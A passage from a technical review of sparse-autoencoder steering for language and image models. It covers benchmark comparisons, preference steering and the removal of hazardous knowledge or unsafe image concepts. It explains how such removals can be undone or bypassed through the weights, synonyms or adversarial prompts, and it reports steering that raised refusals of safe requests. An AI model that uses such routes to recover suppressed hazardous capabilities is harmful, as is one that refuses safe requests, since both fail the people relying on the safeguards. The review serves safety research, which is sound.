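| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.165 | n/a |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The prompting method put an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. LoReFT trains a small low-rank edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

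Prompting scored about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE scored about 0.165 on both. Simple vectors were closer to the SAE than prompting was. Difference in means scored much higher than the SAE at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.297 against 0.177) but only slightly higher at layer 31 of the larger one (0.158 against 0.140). The probe direction scored lower than the SAE in every case.

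Preparing 144 labelled examples for a concept cost less than one cent, so an SAE saves little money when the concept is known in advance. Its advantage is that it provides thousands of directions without anyone having to name the concepts first.

Poor labels explain part of the SAE's low score. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. To correct for this, they chose the latent that best separated the labelled examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 (guessing gives 0.5), but steering did not. The previous section described this gap between detecting a concept and producing it.

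AxBench's main results use addition. In a separate test, clamping scored only 0.088 on average, but the published clamping formula subtracts the raw encoder score, before the bias and threshold, instead of the latent's actual value. If the code does the same, the edit could be large when the latent is inactive, even at a low strength. That would fit Wu and colleagues' observation that low clamping strengths changed the text about as much as high ones. The low score is therefore weak evidence against ordinary clamping.

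### A rebuttal based on better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen use ordinary clamping to argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, including those on cooking, law and sports, rather than asking a language model to describe each latent.

For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active and predicted the tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored the match as if the tag appeared on one post in a thousand. If the latent finds a share R of the tagged posts and raises a false alarm on a share q of the others, the score is

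F = 2R / (1 + R + 999q)

The scoring rule strongly favours latents that rarely fire on posts about other subjects. A latent that finds 60% of the posts about baseball with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% scores 0.46, while one that finds 90% with a false-alarm rate of 1% scores only 0.15.

They dropped rare tags and any latents that barely affected the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. For each pair, they tried 20 clamping values from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation so that no answer was scored at a value chosen using that same answer.

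On Gemma-2-9B, steering with pairs from several forums reached about the same average score as AxBench's LoRA result, at both layer 17 and layer 32. Prompting with the same tags did better. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the results from layer 17 and the other four forums test whether it works beyond the settings it was tuned on. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with it.

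The comparison with LoRA is not fair, because AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list and counted every failure, whereas the newer procedure chooses both the latents and the concepts. It leaves any tag without a good latent out of the average. A user who needs to steer towards a particular subject may find that it is one of the tags left out.

The other reason is that nobody trained LoRA on the new tags. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, which include awkward descriptions of single tokens and code fragments. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to steer toward. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, so LoRA would probably have improved as well.

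Jørgensen and Hansen also list individual tuning as a difference, stating that AxBench used one strength for all latents. But AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept, so individual tuning can't explain the gap.

Their controls support the narrower claim that the improvement doesn't come from an easier judge or different instructions. Steering with 100 random latents and Neuronpedia's labels gave scores close to AxBench's. On the rating for the concept alone, the improvement closed most of the gap between steering and prompting. In another test, the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain comes from picking latents that steer well.

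Together, the two studies suggest that a dictionary contains many latents that steer towards the concept on their label, but that a random latent with an automatic label usually doesn't. To show that SAEs match LoRA, someone would have to fix a list of tags in advance, run every method on all of them and count a tag with no matching latent as a failure.

Even with the better results, Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend the method for products. They call it "an exercise in controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, where a successful edit confirms that a label describes what the latent does.

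### Choosing the edit automatically

AxBench asks a model to mention a concept, which few users want for its own sake. CorrSteer, whose selection rule the previous section explained, aims at better answers. Cho and colleagues pick the latents whose values correlate with success and set each one's strength to its average value over successful answers:

c_i = mean of z_i over the successes

This method adds the sum of c_i·d_i to the activations at every generated token. The sum doesn't depend on those activations, so the SAE isn't needed once the sum has been computed. One version uses a single latent, and another uses one latent per layer.

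On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the version with one latent per layer raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, while fine-tuning raised it to 55.8%. Steering changed 879 answers and made about 185 of them (21%) wrong, while fine-tuning changed 2,724 and made about 1,120 (41%) wrong. The net gains were nearly the same, but steering introduced far fewer new errors, which matters when an updated model needs to stay predictable.

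The results on safety are less favourable. Cho and colleagues used several multiples of the default strength to steer Gemma-2-2B towards refusing harmful requests. They also measured how often it refused safe requests that only sound harmful.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.4% | 5.3% | 52.3% |
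| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 (default) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

They recommend the default because no other setting is better on every measure, but the same is true of the three lower strengths. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 1 increases correct refusals by 5.7 percentage points and mistaken ones by 12.4, so many services would prefer the lower strength. At twice the default, the model breaks down and refuses far less than it did without steering, so a user who raises the strength to be safe can make the model less safe.

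MMLU accuracy hardly changed between strengths 0 and 1, although mistaken refusals rose ninefold. A test of general knowledge can miss a side effect that users would notice immediately. The 27.1% gain on this set of harmful requests reported in the project summary doesn't match the table, where the largest gain is 14 percentage points.

Steering random latents in the same way cut MMLU accuracy to 6.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the random edits must have stopped the model from giving usable answers. The selected latents do less damage than random ones at these strengths, but this control didn't test how well random latents could do with weaker steering.

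In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that were active when a model solved a mathematics problem in English but not when it failed on the same problem in another language. They then added those latents' directions while the model worked in the other language. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on 311 mathematics problems.

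| Edit | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Selected latents | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Random latents | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |

The random latents did slightly better than the selected ones in Vietnamese. In Thai, the selected latents increased the number of problems solved by only three. Among these languages, the selection clearly seems to matter only in Korean. Song and colleagues also chose the latents using right and wrong answers from the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

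Suppressing the selected latents while the model worked in English gave stronger evidence. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%, depending on which language pair the latents came from, while suppressing random latents lowered it to about 55%. The model seems to depend somewhat on the selected latents, even though adding them elsewhere helps only slightly.

### Choosing the edit for each prompt

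A fixed edit applies to every request, including those where it makes no sense. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a new set of latents for each prompt. It aims to make answers more like the ones people prefer, which developers usually achieve by fine-tuning.

The method uses one SAE at an early layer to read the prompt and another at a later layer to edit the answer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer was preferred and the other rejected. For each prompt latent i and answer latent j, it computes

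A_ij = average of g_i · (share of tokens activating j in the preferred answer − same share in the rejected answer)

where g_i is 1 if latent i is unusually active on the prompt and 0 otherwise. A negative A_ij means that, after prompts of this kind, latent j is more common in bad answers. This takes no gradient training, only counting.

For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 most active prompt latents, adds up their rows of A and selects the 16 answer latents with the lowest totals. On each token, it lowers the selected latents that are active by 0.2 times the activation of the strongest latent on that token, but never below zero. If the strongest latent is at 10, a selected latent at 5 falls to 3 and one at 1.5 falls to 0.

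Wedgwood and colleagues measured the results with two tests in which a language model judges the answers. The table lists the MT-Bench score, out of 10, before the slash and the AlpacaEval score, a percentage, after it. DPO is a common method for fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.91 / 17.5 | 4.39 / 21.1 | 4.12 / 13.5 |
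| Prompt prefix | 3.84 / 15.3 | 4.60 / 22.5 | 3.88 / 11.7 |
| Fixed SAE edit | 3.49 / 9.3 | 4.33 / 13.6 | 3.24 / 8.6 |
| Single dense direction | 4.32 / 16.9 | 4.36 / 18.9 | 4.48 / 13.0 |
| DSPA | 4.39 / 19.3 | 5.02 / 20.0 | 4.86 / 17.8 |
| DPO | 4.36 / 15.8 | 5.05 / 17.4 | 5.52 / 24.6 |

DSPA did better than the fixed SAE edit in all six comparisons, so choosing the latents for each prompt helps. It beat the unchanged model in five of six, losing slightly on AlpacaEval with Gemma-2-9B. DPO did far better than DSPA on Qwen3-8B. Wedgwood and colleagues say they tuned DPO only a little, so it might do better elsewhere too. Building the table A for Qwen3-8B took about a fifteenth of DPO's training time, on one graphics card instead of four.

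MMLU is a poor test of whether a model can still write, because its multiple-choice questions need only a single letter as an answer. DSPA appeared to preserve general ability, changing MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model. But the fixed SAE edit also left MMLU accuracy unchanged while ruining the written answers. Checks for side effects should therefore include longer answers.

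DSPA works with little data on two of the three models. With 250 pairs of answers instead of about 61,000, it scored 4.82 on MT-Bench with Gemma-2-9B and 4.69 with Qwen3-8B, still well above the unchanged models. With Gemma-2-2B it scored 3.95, almost no gain.

Wedgwood and colleagues could examine what DSPA changes because the latents it edits have descriptions. Of the 50 latents it weakens most, 34 concern the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 random latents. DSPA seems to improve the style of answers more than their content. Language models used as judges are sensitive to style, so human readers might see a smaller improvement. Other methods, such as FSRL, train a small network to choose the edits instead of choosing them by counting.

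### Changing which latents Top-K keeps

With a Top-K SAE, a user can also steer by changing which latents are selected. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent a relevance between 0 and 1, based on how similar the texts that activate it are to sample text on the desired topic. They multiply each latent's score by its relevance before choosing the top k, then decode the chosen latents with their original scores.

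Suppose k = 2, three latents have scores of 5, 4 and 3, and their relevance to medicine is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Top-K would normally keep the first two. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.0, 3.6 and 2.4, so the method keeps the last two, with their original values of 4 and 3. Each latent it keeps has the value the encoder computed for it, so there is no strength to tune.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, using prompts with medical metaphors such as a broken heart, and measured the distance between the output and real medical text. The distance was 1.30 for the unchanged model and 1.22 for a fine-tuned one. Swapping latents at layer 0 gave 1.286, a difference from the unchanged model that is well within the spread of the measurements. Swapping them at layer 6 gave 1.364, which is further from medical text than the unchanged model's output. Clamping five latents to ten times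 their value gave about 1.35 and mostly produced meaningless, repetitive text.

After about 12 minutes of setup, the method took 62 seconds per topic, compared with 334 seconds for fine-tuning. Its text was more grammatical than the fine-tuned model's, with an average acceptability score of 0.5 against 0.25. But the unchanged model scored 0.42, so fine-tuning had evidently damaged the model, making it a weak baseline. The method's text was readable but hardly more medical than the unchanged model's.

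One likely cause is that the method passes on the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back. At layer 6, the reconstruction alone turned an ordinary sentence into fragments, even without steering. Adding the error term would be an obvious first improvement. The experiments date from September 2024, when few open dictionaries existed, so they may not show the best the selection step can do.

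### Removing knowledge

A developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject while keeping everything else, which means steering downwards. Clamping a latent to zero subtracts z_f·d_f from the activation. Clamping it to a negative value −c subtracts (z_f + c)·d_f, which pushes the activation further than removing the feature would.

Setting a latent to zero is often not enough to remove a concept. The concept may be split over several latents, and some of it may lie in the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Joshi and colleagues add that latents don't come in opposite pairs, so switching off a latent for truth doesn't make a model lie.

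In 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tested whether changing SAE latents could make small Gemma models unlearn hazardous biology, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. Setting latents to zero had little effect. Setting a single well-chosen latent to a negative value could make the model fail some of the questions, with few side effects outside biology. Removing more of the knowledge required changing many latents at once, which caused side effects as bad as or worse than those of RMU, a fine-tuning method for unlearning. They concluded that SAEs would need to improve before they could compete with fine-tuning.

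Part of the problem was that the edit applied wherever a chosen latent was active. If the latents fire by mistake on 1% of ordinary tokens, a 100-token text has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken edit. If the edit applies only when at least five tokens activate the latents, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Mistakes tend to cluster in real text, so the true chance would be higher than 0.3%, but the reduction is still large.

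In 2025, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues built Dynamic SAE Guardrails on this idea. The method picks latents that are much more active on the hazardous text than on ordinary text, and measures the share of a prompt's tokens that activate them. It clamps the latents to a negative value only when that share passes a threshold. The team reported that it balanced forgetting and general ability better than leading fine-tuning methods, including RMU, and was more resistant to attempts to reteach the model the subject. The early negative result is therefore stronger evidence against unconditional edits than against SAEs. DSPA, which shares some authors with this work, applies the same principle to preferences.

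The advantage depends on having a narrow target that is easy to recognise. In another favourable case, cited by Wu and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and colleagues stopped a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) in its code. Their 2024 work found that the method had the best trade-off of those they compared. Outside such cases the guardrail method looks weaker. Cho and colleagues used it as a general steering method on three tasks, and compared the share of changed answers that it spoiled with the share that fine-tuning spoiled. Its share was smaller on only one task.

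These edits hide knowledge without erasing it from the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can recover it by running the model without the SAE. The method suits a company that serves a model from its own computers, but it offers no protection once the weights are public. Tomer Ashuach and colleagues tried to fix this in 2025 with CRISP, which trains the model's own weights to suppress the chosen latents.

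Test scores can drop even if the model still has the hazardous knowledge. A strong edit may stop the model from answering any biology-style question, or from picking an answer letter at all. A developer should therefore also test harmless questions from the same field, ask for free-form answers, and rephrase the hazardous questions in words that may not activate the chosen latents.

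## Controlling what an image generator draws

Developers of image generators also want to remove things their models have learned, such as nudity, violence or the style of a living artist. The effect of an edit is easier to judge in a picture than in text. A generator that starts from the same random noise draws the same picture again, so a user can compare the picture with and without the edit.

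### Two places to attach an SAE

In a text-to-image diffusion model, a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and then a second network, the denoiser, turns random noise into an image step by step. At each step, the denoiser uses the token vectors to estimate the noise in the current image, and the generator removes part of that noise. Fast models take one to four steps, while others take 20 to 100. In Stable Diffusion, a family of open generators, the denoiser is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small grid of activations (the bottleneck) and then enlarges it again. Newer generators such as FLUX use a transformer as the denoiser.

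Many generators run the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

ε = ε_empty + s(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Here ε is the noise estimate, and the guidance scale s is often around 7.5. Researchers call this classifier-free guidance. A negative prompt replaces the empty one, so writing "nudity" there pushes the image away from nudity. This requires no extra computation and is the obvious baseline for any removal method.

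An SAE can work on the token vectors or on the denoiser's activations. The token vectors only have to be edited once per image, and the same SAE can serve several generators if they share a text encoder, but the edit affects the whole picture. Inside the denoiser, a user can restrict the edit to one region, one layer or certain steps. This takes more work, because the edit has to be repeated at each step where it applies, and training the SAE requires activations from many generated images.

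### Steering through the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained a Top-K SAE on activations from layer 10 of 12 in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The SAE has 3,072 latents (an expansion factor of 4) and k = 32. They trained it on I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The encoder accepts at most 77 tokens per prompt, so the set contains about 360,000 token positions, and a 400-million-token training run repeats each position about 1,100 times.

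To steer, the user writes a short prompt C that describes the concept. For nudity, Kim and Ghadiyaram used a list of words such as "naked", "bare" and "exposed". The text encoder turns C into activations x_C, and the SAE's encoder turns those into latents z_C. The method then edits the activations x of the user's real prompt:

x′ = x + λ W_dec z_C

A negative λ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. Each token of C affects the token at the same position in the prompt. Users don't have to search for the right latent or read its label, because the edit uses whichever latents the concept prompt activates.

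The method is less sparse than its name suggests. Kim and Ghadiyaram switch off the Top-K step when they steer, because they found that it discards information needed for removing the concept and for keeping the image quality. Every latent with a positive score then contributes to the edit. Let e_C be the part of x_C that the SAE fails to reconstruct in this mode. By definition, W_dec z_C = x_C − b_pre − e_C, so the edit adds

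λ(x_C − b_pre − e_C)

The edit is therefore the concept prompt's own activation minus the SAE's offset and its reconstruction error. To test whether the SAE contributes anything, Kim and Ghadiyaram tried adding λx_C alone and with only one of the two subtractions. In their sample images, these simpler edits removed nudity less completely or spoiled the picture. They report no removal rates for this test, so it is weak evidence that the SAE does better than plain arithmetic on the embeddings. The test also provides little evidence about individual readable latents, because the edit mixes so many of them.

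The table compares the method with several alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column gives the share of images that still showed nudity on I2P, and the second gives the share that still showed violence on 750 prompts designed to produce it. The last two columns measure quality on ordinary photo captions. FID is a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, so higher is better.

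| Method | Nudity | Violence | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.8% | 99.6% | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 94.8% | 18.3 | 30.1 |
| TraSCE (guidance while generating) | 0.45% | 72.4% | 17.4 | 29.9 |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | 0.36% | 43.7% | 18.7 | 30.8 |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 2.87% | 86.0% | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| MACE (fine-tuning) | 1.51% | n/a | 16.8 | 28.7 |

On nudity, the lead is small in absolute terms. The steered model produced about 17 nude images from 4,703 prompts, compared with 21 for TraSCE, 35 for a negative prompt and about 840 for the unchanged model. The SAE's training data also included these prompts. The violence result is more impressive because a negative prompt barely reduced violent content. Only the strongest setting of SLD, another guidance method, did better (40.4%), and it badly damaged image quality, with an FID of 28.75. On prompts written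 to defeat such safeguards, the method did better on average than every alternative tested except MACE.

Steering raised the FID slightly more than a negative prompt did but kept images closer to their prompts. Kim and Ghadiyaram also showed 22 people pairs of images made from 50 safe prompts. Participants preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%, and otherwise chose neither. Generating an image took 3.16 seconds with steering and 3.02 without it. TraSCE took 15.62 seconds, so Kim and Ghadiyaram claim their method is about five times faster than the best earlier one.

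The choice of layer mattered more for violence than for nudity. Training the SAE on layer 8 instead of layer 10 raised the nudity rate from 0.36% to 0.45% and the violence rate from 44% to 84%. A layer that works for one concept may fail for another, so users should test each concept separately.

For photographic styles, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a larger SAE on layer 11, with k = 64 and an expansion factor of 64, using 4,000 prompts that ChatGPT wrote about 40 styles. They also trained SAEs with k = 64 and an expansion factor of 16 for SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, and for FLUX. Moving λ from −1 to 1 with the concept "minimalist" turned a crowded landscape into a plain one. The concept "full shot" changed a close-up of a dog's face into a picture of the whole dog, and other concepts made a car blue or gave a tree autumn leaves.

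Concept Sliders, an earlier method, trains a separate LoRA adapter for each such edit, whereas one SAE covers them all. But the evidence for style and object edits consists of selected examples, with no success rates, and some of the examples show side effects. Adding "winter" to a picture of a tree and a bench removed the tree's leaves, which makes sense, but at high strengths it also changed the bench's design.

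### What the denoiser's layers and steps contain

Editing the denoiser requires knowing where a concept is in it. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained Top-K SAEs with k = 32 on several layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fed in slightly noised photographs with an empty prompt, averaged the activations over each photograph, and looked at which photographs activated each latent most.

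On photographs of pets, latents at the bottleneck grouped animals by their position in the frame. Latents from the second upsampling layer after the bottleneck separated breeds such as Samoyed and Keeshond, and those from the next layer responded to textures such as grass. GPT-4o classified 47% of the most active latents in the breed layer as fine-grained, compared with 25% at the bottleneck, although Kim and colleagues warn that its classifications were noisy. On a collection of very different objects, such as ships and elephants, the bottleneck latents separated the classes better, probably because shape alone is enough to tell them apart. The best layer for finding a concept therefore depends partly on what the user needs to distinguish it from.

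The denoising step at which an edit starts also matters. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) tried to identify a picture's object and style from its SAE latents at each of 100 steps. Accuracy on objects improved as the noise cleared, while accuracy on styles began to rise only around step 30. An edit to an object should therefore probably start at the first step, but an edit to a style may be able to start later.

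### Removing styles and objects inside the denoiser

Cywiński and Deja use these latents to remove concepts from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on 50 artistic styles and 20 objects. They first disabled the U-Net's cross-attention blocks (the parts that bring in the prompt) one at a time. Disabling one block damaged objects the most, and disabling another almost entirely removed the style. They trained a separate SAE on each of these two blocks, using BatchTopK with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 16, which gave each SAE 20,480 latents.

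At each step, they score every latent by its share of the total activation on pictures with the concept, minus its share on pictures without it:

score_i = m_i / Σ_j m_j − m′_i / Σ_j m′_j

where m_i is latent i's average value on pictures with the concept and m′_i its average on the others. Dividing by the totals keeps latents that are active on everything from dominating the ranking. For a style, the method selects only the highest-scoring latent at each step. For an object, it selects about two on average.

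While the model generates an image, the method changes a selected latent only when its value z_i exceeds its average over the whole validation set. The new value is γ m_i z_i, where γ is negative and m_i is the latent's average on pictures with the concept. For example, if γ = −1, m_i = 2 and z_i = 3, the new value is −6. The method then decodes the latents and adds the reconstruction error back, as in the clamping procedure of the previous section. Setting γ = −1 worked for every style, but objects needed values from −1 to −30, tuned separately for each one.

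The table shows results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that uses classifiers to check what is in each picture. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. The first three columns show results for removing a style, and the last three show results for removing an object. SalUn and ESD fine-tune the model, while SEOT edits the text embeddings.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles intact | Objects intact | Object removed | Other objects intact | Styles intact |
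|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |

The SAE is clearly the best of these methods for removing styles, because it removed nearly as much as ESD with far less damage. It is weaker on objects, where SalUn removed slightly more and did much less harm, and almost a quarter of the SAE's pictures no longer showed the requested style. Styles may be easier to remove because a single latent per step is enough and because a style covers the whole picture, whereas removing an object leaves a hole that the model has to fill.

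Cywiński and Deja also removed six styles one after another. The fine-tuning methods increasingly damaged everything else, while the SAE method kept other styles and objects largely intact.

Both SAEs had seen all 50 styles during training. To test whether this matters, Cywiński and Deja trained another on only 25 of them. It removed 99.8% of the styles it had seen but only 51% of the ones it had not. When it was used to remove an unseen style, the share of other styles that stayed recognisable fell to 67%. A developer asked to remove a new style, for example by the artist, may need to retrain the SAE with examples of that style.

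*SAEmnesia* (2025) proposes a rival method that trains the SAE with labels. It makes the related criticism that ordinary SAE training can spread one concept over several latents, so removing the concept takes more computation. Cywiński and Deja needed only a small number of latents, which suggests that this is not a serious problem for the styles in their training data. It may be more of a problem for objects, where their results were weaker.

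### Editing one region

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained Top-K SAEs on four blocks of SDXL Turbo's U-Net, using pictures from 1.5 million prompts. Their best SAEs had 5,120 latents and k = 160. Each SAE describes the change its block makes to the activations, so its latents show what that block contributes.

Of the four blocks, one near the start seems to determine the composition of the picture. The first block after the bottleneck adds objects and local detail, and the next adds colour, texture and style. The block in the bottleneck is harder to interpret, and editing it has little effect.

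Because the denoiser keeps a grid of activations, a user can paint a mask over part of the picture and add a latent's decoder direction only there:

x′_ij = x_ij + A_ij d

A_ij is the chosen strength at grid position (i, j), and it is zero outside the mask.

The SAEs were trained on one-step generation but also worked on SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and on the ordinary SDXL model, which takes 20 or more steps. This may be partly because the active latents change little after the early steps.

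Ordinary SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, so an edit's effect depends on how it is applied to the prompted and empty runs. Suppose adding the direction shifts a run's noise estimate by δ. By the formula above, adding it in both runs changes the final estimate by only δ. Adding it in the prompted run and subtracting it in the empty run changes the final estimate by (2s − 1)δ, or 14δ when s is 7.5. Surkov and colleagues found that adding it in both runs largely suppressed the edit, and they use the add-and-subtract method.

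To measure how well latents carry visual content, researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as a pig and a bunny with big eyes, then moved the most distinctive latents from one picture into the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE latents brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons or plain activation differences did for the same amount of visible change. The plain differences were still highly effective, and the SAE's results approached theirs as more latents were transferred. The SAE mainly gives finer control over how much to transfer.

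The exception was deleting an object. In a typical failure, the object disappeared from the masked region but appeared elsewhere in the picture. The prompt still included the object, and the edit only prevented the model from drawing it in the masked region.

### Diffusion transformers

Surkov and colleagues also showed a few edits on a fast version of FLUX, and later work has tested transformers more thoroughly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They used L1, Top-K and JumpReLU SAEs at five layers, with five ways of preparing the input. Some SAEs reconstructed the activations well while using only a small part of their dictionary, so low reconstruction error is again a poor guide to how many concepts a user will find.

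The paper's main contribution is a way to find a latent from a phrase such as "red dress" without writing a label for every latent. For each latent, the method collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, turns each patch into a vector. The method then averages these vectors, giving more weight to patches that activate the latent more strongly, and compares the result with the vector for the phrase.

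Comparing the phrase directly with each latent may match the wrong part of the phrase. In an invented example, the first coordinate of the shared space stands for "dress" and the second for "red". The phrase "red dress" is at (0.8, 0.6), a latent for dresses is at (1, 0) and a latent for red things is at (0, 1). The phrase's dot products with the two latents are 0.8 and 0.6, so the search returns the dress latent, which is useless for changing the colour. Subtracting the vector for "dress", (1, 0), from the phrase's vector leaves (−0.2, 0.6), and the search now returns the red latent.

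Xu and colleagues then add the latent's direction inside a mask, with its strength scaled to the typical length of the activations. Across 1,000 test cases covering colours, materials, patterns and similar details, the subtraction gave larger gains on average than the direct search, but it wasn't consistently better at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. In the best case, the single latent achieved 86% of the gain from a dense direction. That dense direction was calculated from a finished picture of the desired result, which a user would not normally have.

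These gains are probably overstated, because Xu and colleagues measured several strengths for each case and then chose the best. In one of their examples, doubling the strength did not bring the dress any closer to red but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

*DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders instead of SAEs on the fast version of FLUX. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input through a few active latents. The transcoders balanced sparsity and accuracy about as well as SAEs, and they make it possible to trace how one latent influences another.

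### Compared with fine-tuning and negative prompts

A negative prompt is the first thing to try, since it needs no training and removed 96% of the nudity on I2P. However, it did little against violence, and it requires classifier-free guidance, which SDXL Turbo does not use by default. The text-encoder SAE is the natural next step because it can be trained on prompts alone and adds about 5% to generation time.

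An SAE in the denoiser takes much more computing to set up. Cywiński and Deja trained their two SAEs for 28 and 59 hours on one graphics card, and saving all the activations from their 81,600 pictures would take about 2.7 TB per SAE. Once the SAEs are trained, removing another concept only requires computing a few scores and adjusting γ. The method uses 2.8 GB of memory and 0.2 GB of storage and slows generation by about 10%, whereas SalUn uses 30.8 GB of memory and 4 GB of storage. Fine-tuning is probably less work for permanently removing a single concept, but an SAE makes more sense when the list of concepts is long or keeps changing.

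As with language models, both SAE methods leave the weights unchanged, so the company or anyone else with a copy of the model can turn an edit off at once. Fine-tuning does change the model that people download, but Cywiński and Deja found that suitable prompts could bring back styles that most fine-tuning methods had supposedly removed.

Average quality scores can miss damage to related concepts. The word list for nudity includes "bare", "exposed" and "stripped", which also describe winter trees, brick walls and old furniture. Ordinary photo captions rarely include such cases, so the FID and CLIP scores could look fine even if the edit ruined those images. A better test would use the concept's close neighbours, such as swimwear, classical sculpture and medical drawings for nudity, or other Impressionists for Monet.

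### Failed removals and concepts that return

An edit that is too weak leaves traces of the concept, while one that is too strong changes faces, objects or the layout. Comparing pictures made from the same noise at several edit strengths usually shows both limits. Checking the whole picture is important because an object that seems deleted may have moved elsewhere in it.

Automatic scores can make removal look more or less successful than it was. A ruined picture counts as a success if the classifier no longer recognises the concept. Scores can also count false failures, as happened when Cywiński and Deja tested object removal against prompts designed to bring the object back. Their classifier always picks one of 20 objects, even when the picture contains none of them, so it sometimes picked the removed object by chance, which counted as a failure. A separate measure of how closely the pictures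 matched the object's name barely changed (0.233 before the attack and 0.240 after).

A removed concept can also return through other words, because the edit covers only the directions found from its examples. For instance, an edit might subtract just enough of one direction to cancel the concept in one prompt. If another wording expresses the concept equally strongly along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the first, the edit cancels only half of it. Using a list of synonyms as the concept prompt helps, but no list includes every euphemism, foreign word or famous painting's title that evokes the concept.

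Editing the text embeddings leaves the denoiser able to draw the concept from any token vectors that lead it there. *SAEmnesia* raises this objection to steering only the text encoder. Editing the denoiser depends less on wording, because different phrases for the same thing should produce similar activations once the picture takes shape. It can still fail if new wording produces a version of the concept that activates other latents, or activates the chosen ones too weakly to trigger the edit. A fair test therefore needs prompts that describe the concept without naming it, written by someone who has not seen the examples used to choose the latents.

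## Fine-tuning with sparse, readable adapters

Steering works only if a person or a selection rule picks the right latents. Fine-tuning learns its changes from examples and often did better than steering in the comparisons above, but nobody can read the weight changes it produces. Some researchers have tried to combine the two by making the trained part sparse. TopKLoRA adds Top-K selection to a LoRA adapter, FSRL trains a small network to edit the latents of a frozen SAE, and TopK language models use Top-K selection throughout training.

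### Why ordinary LoRA units have no fixed meaning

LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a frozen weight matrix. For an input x, the r numbers in Ax look much like latents, since each one comes from a row of A and controls how much of a column of B the adapter adds. However, for any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

An adapter made of BM⁻¹ and MA therefore gives the same output as the original on every input, but its units have the values MAx instead of Ax.

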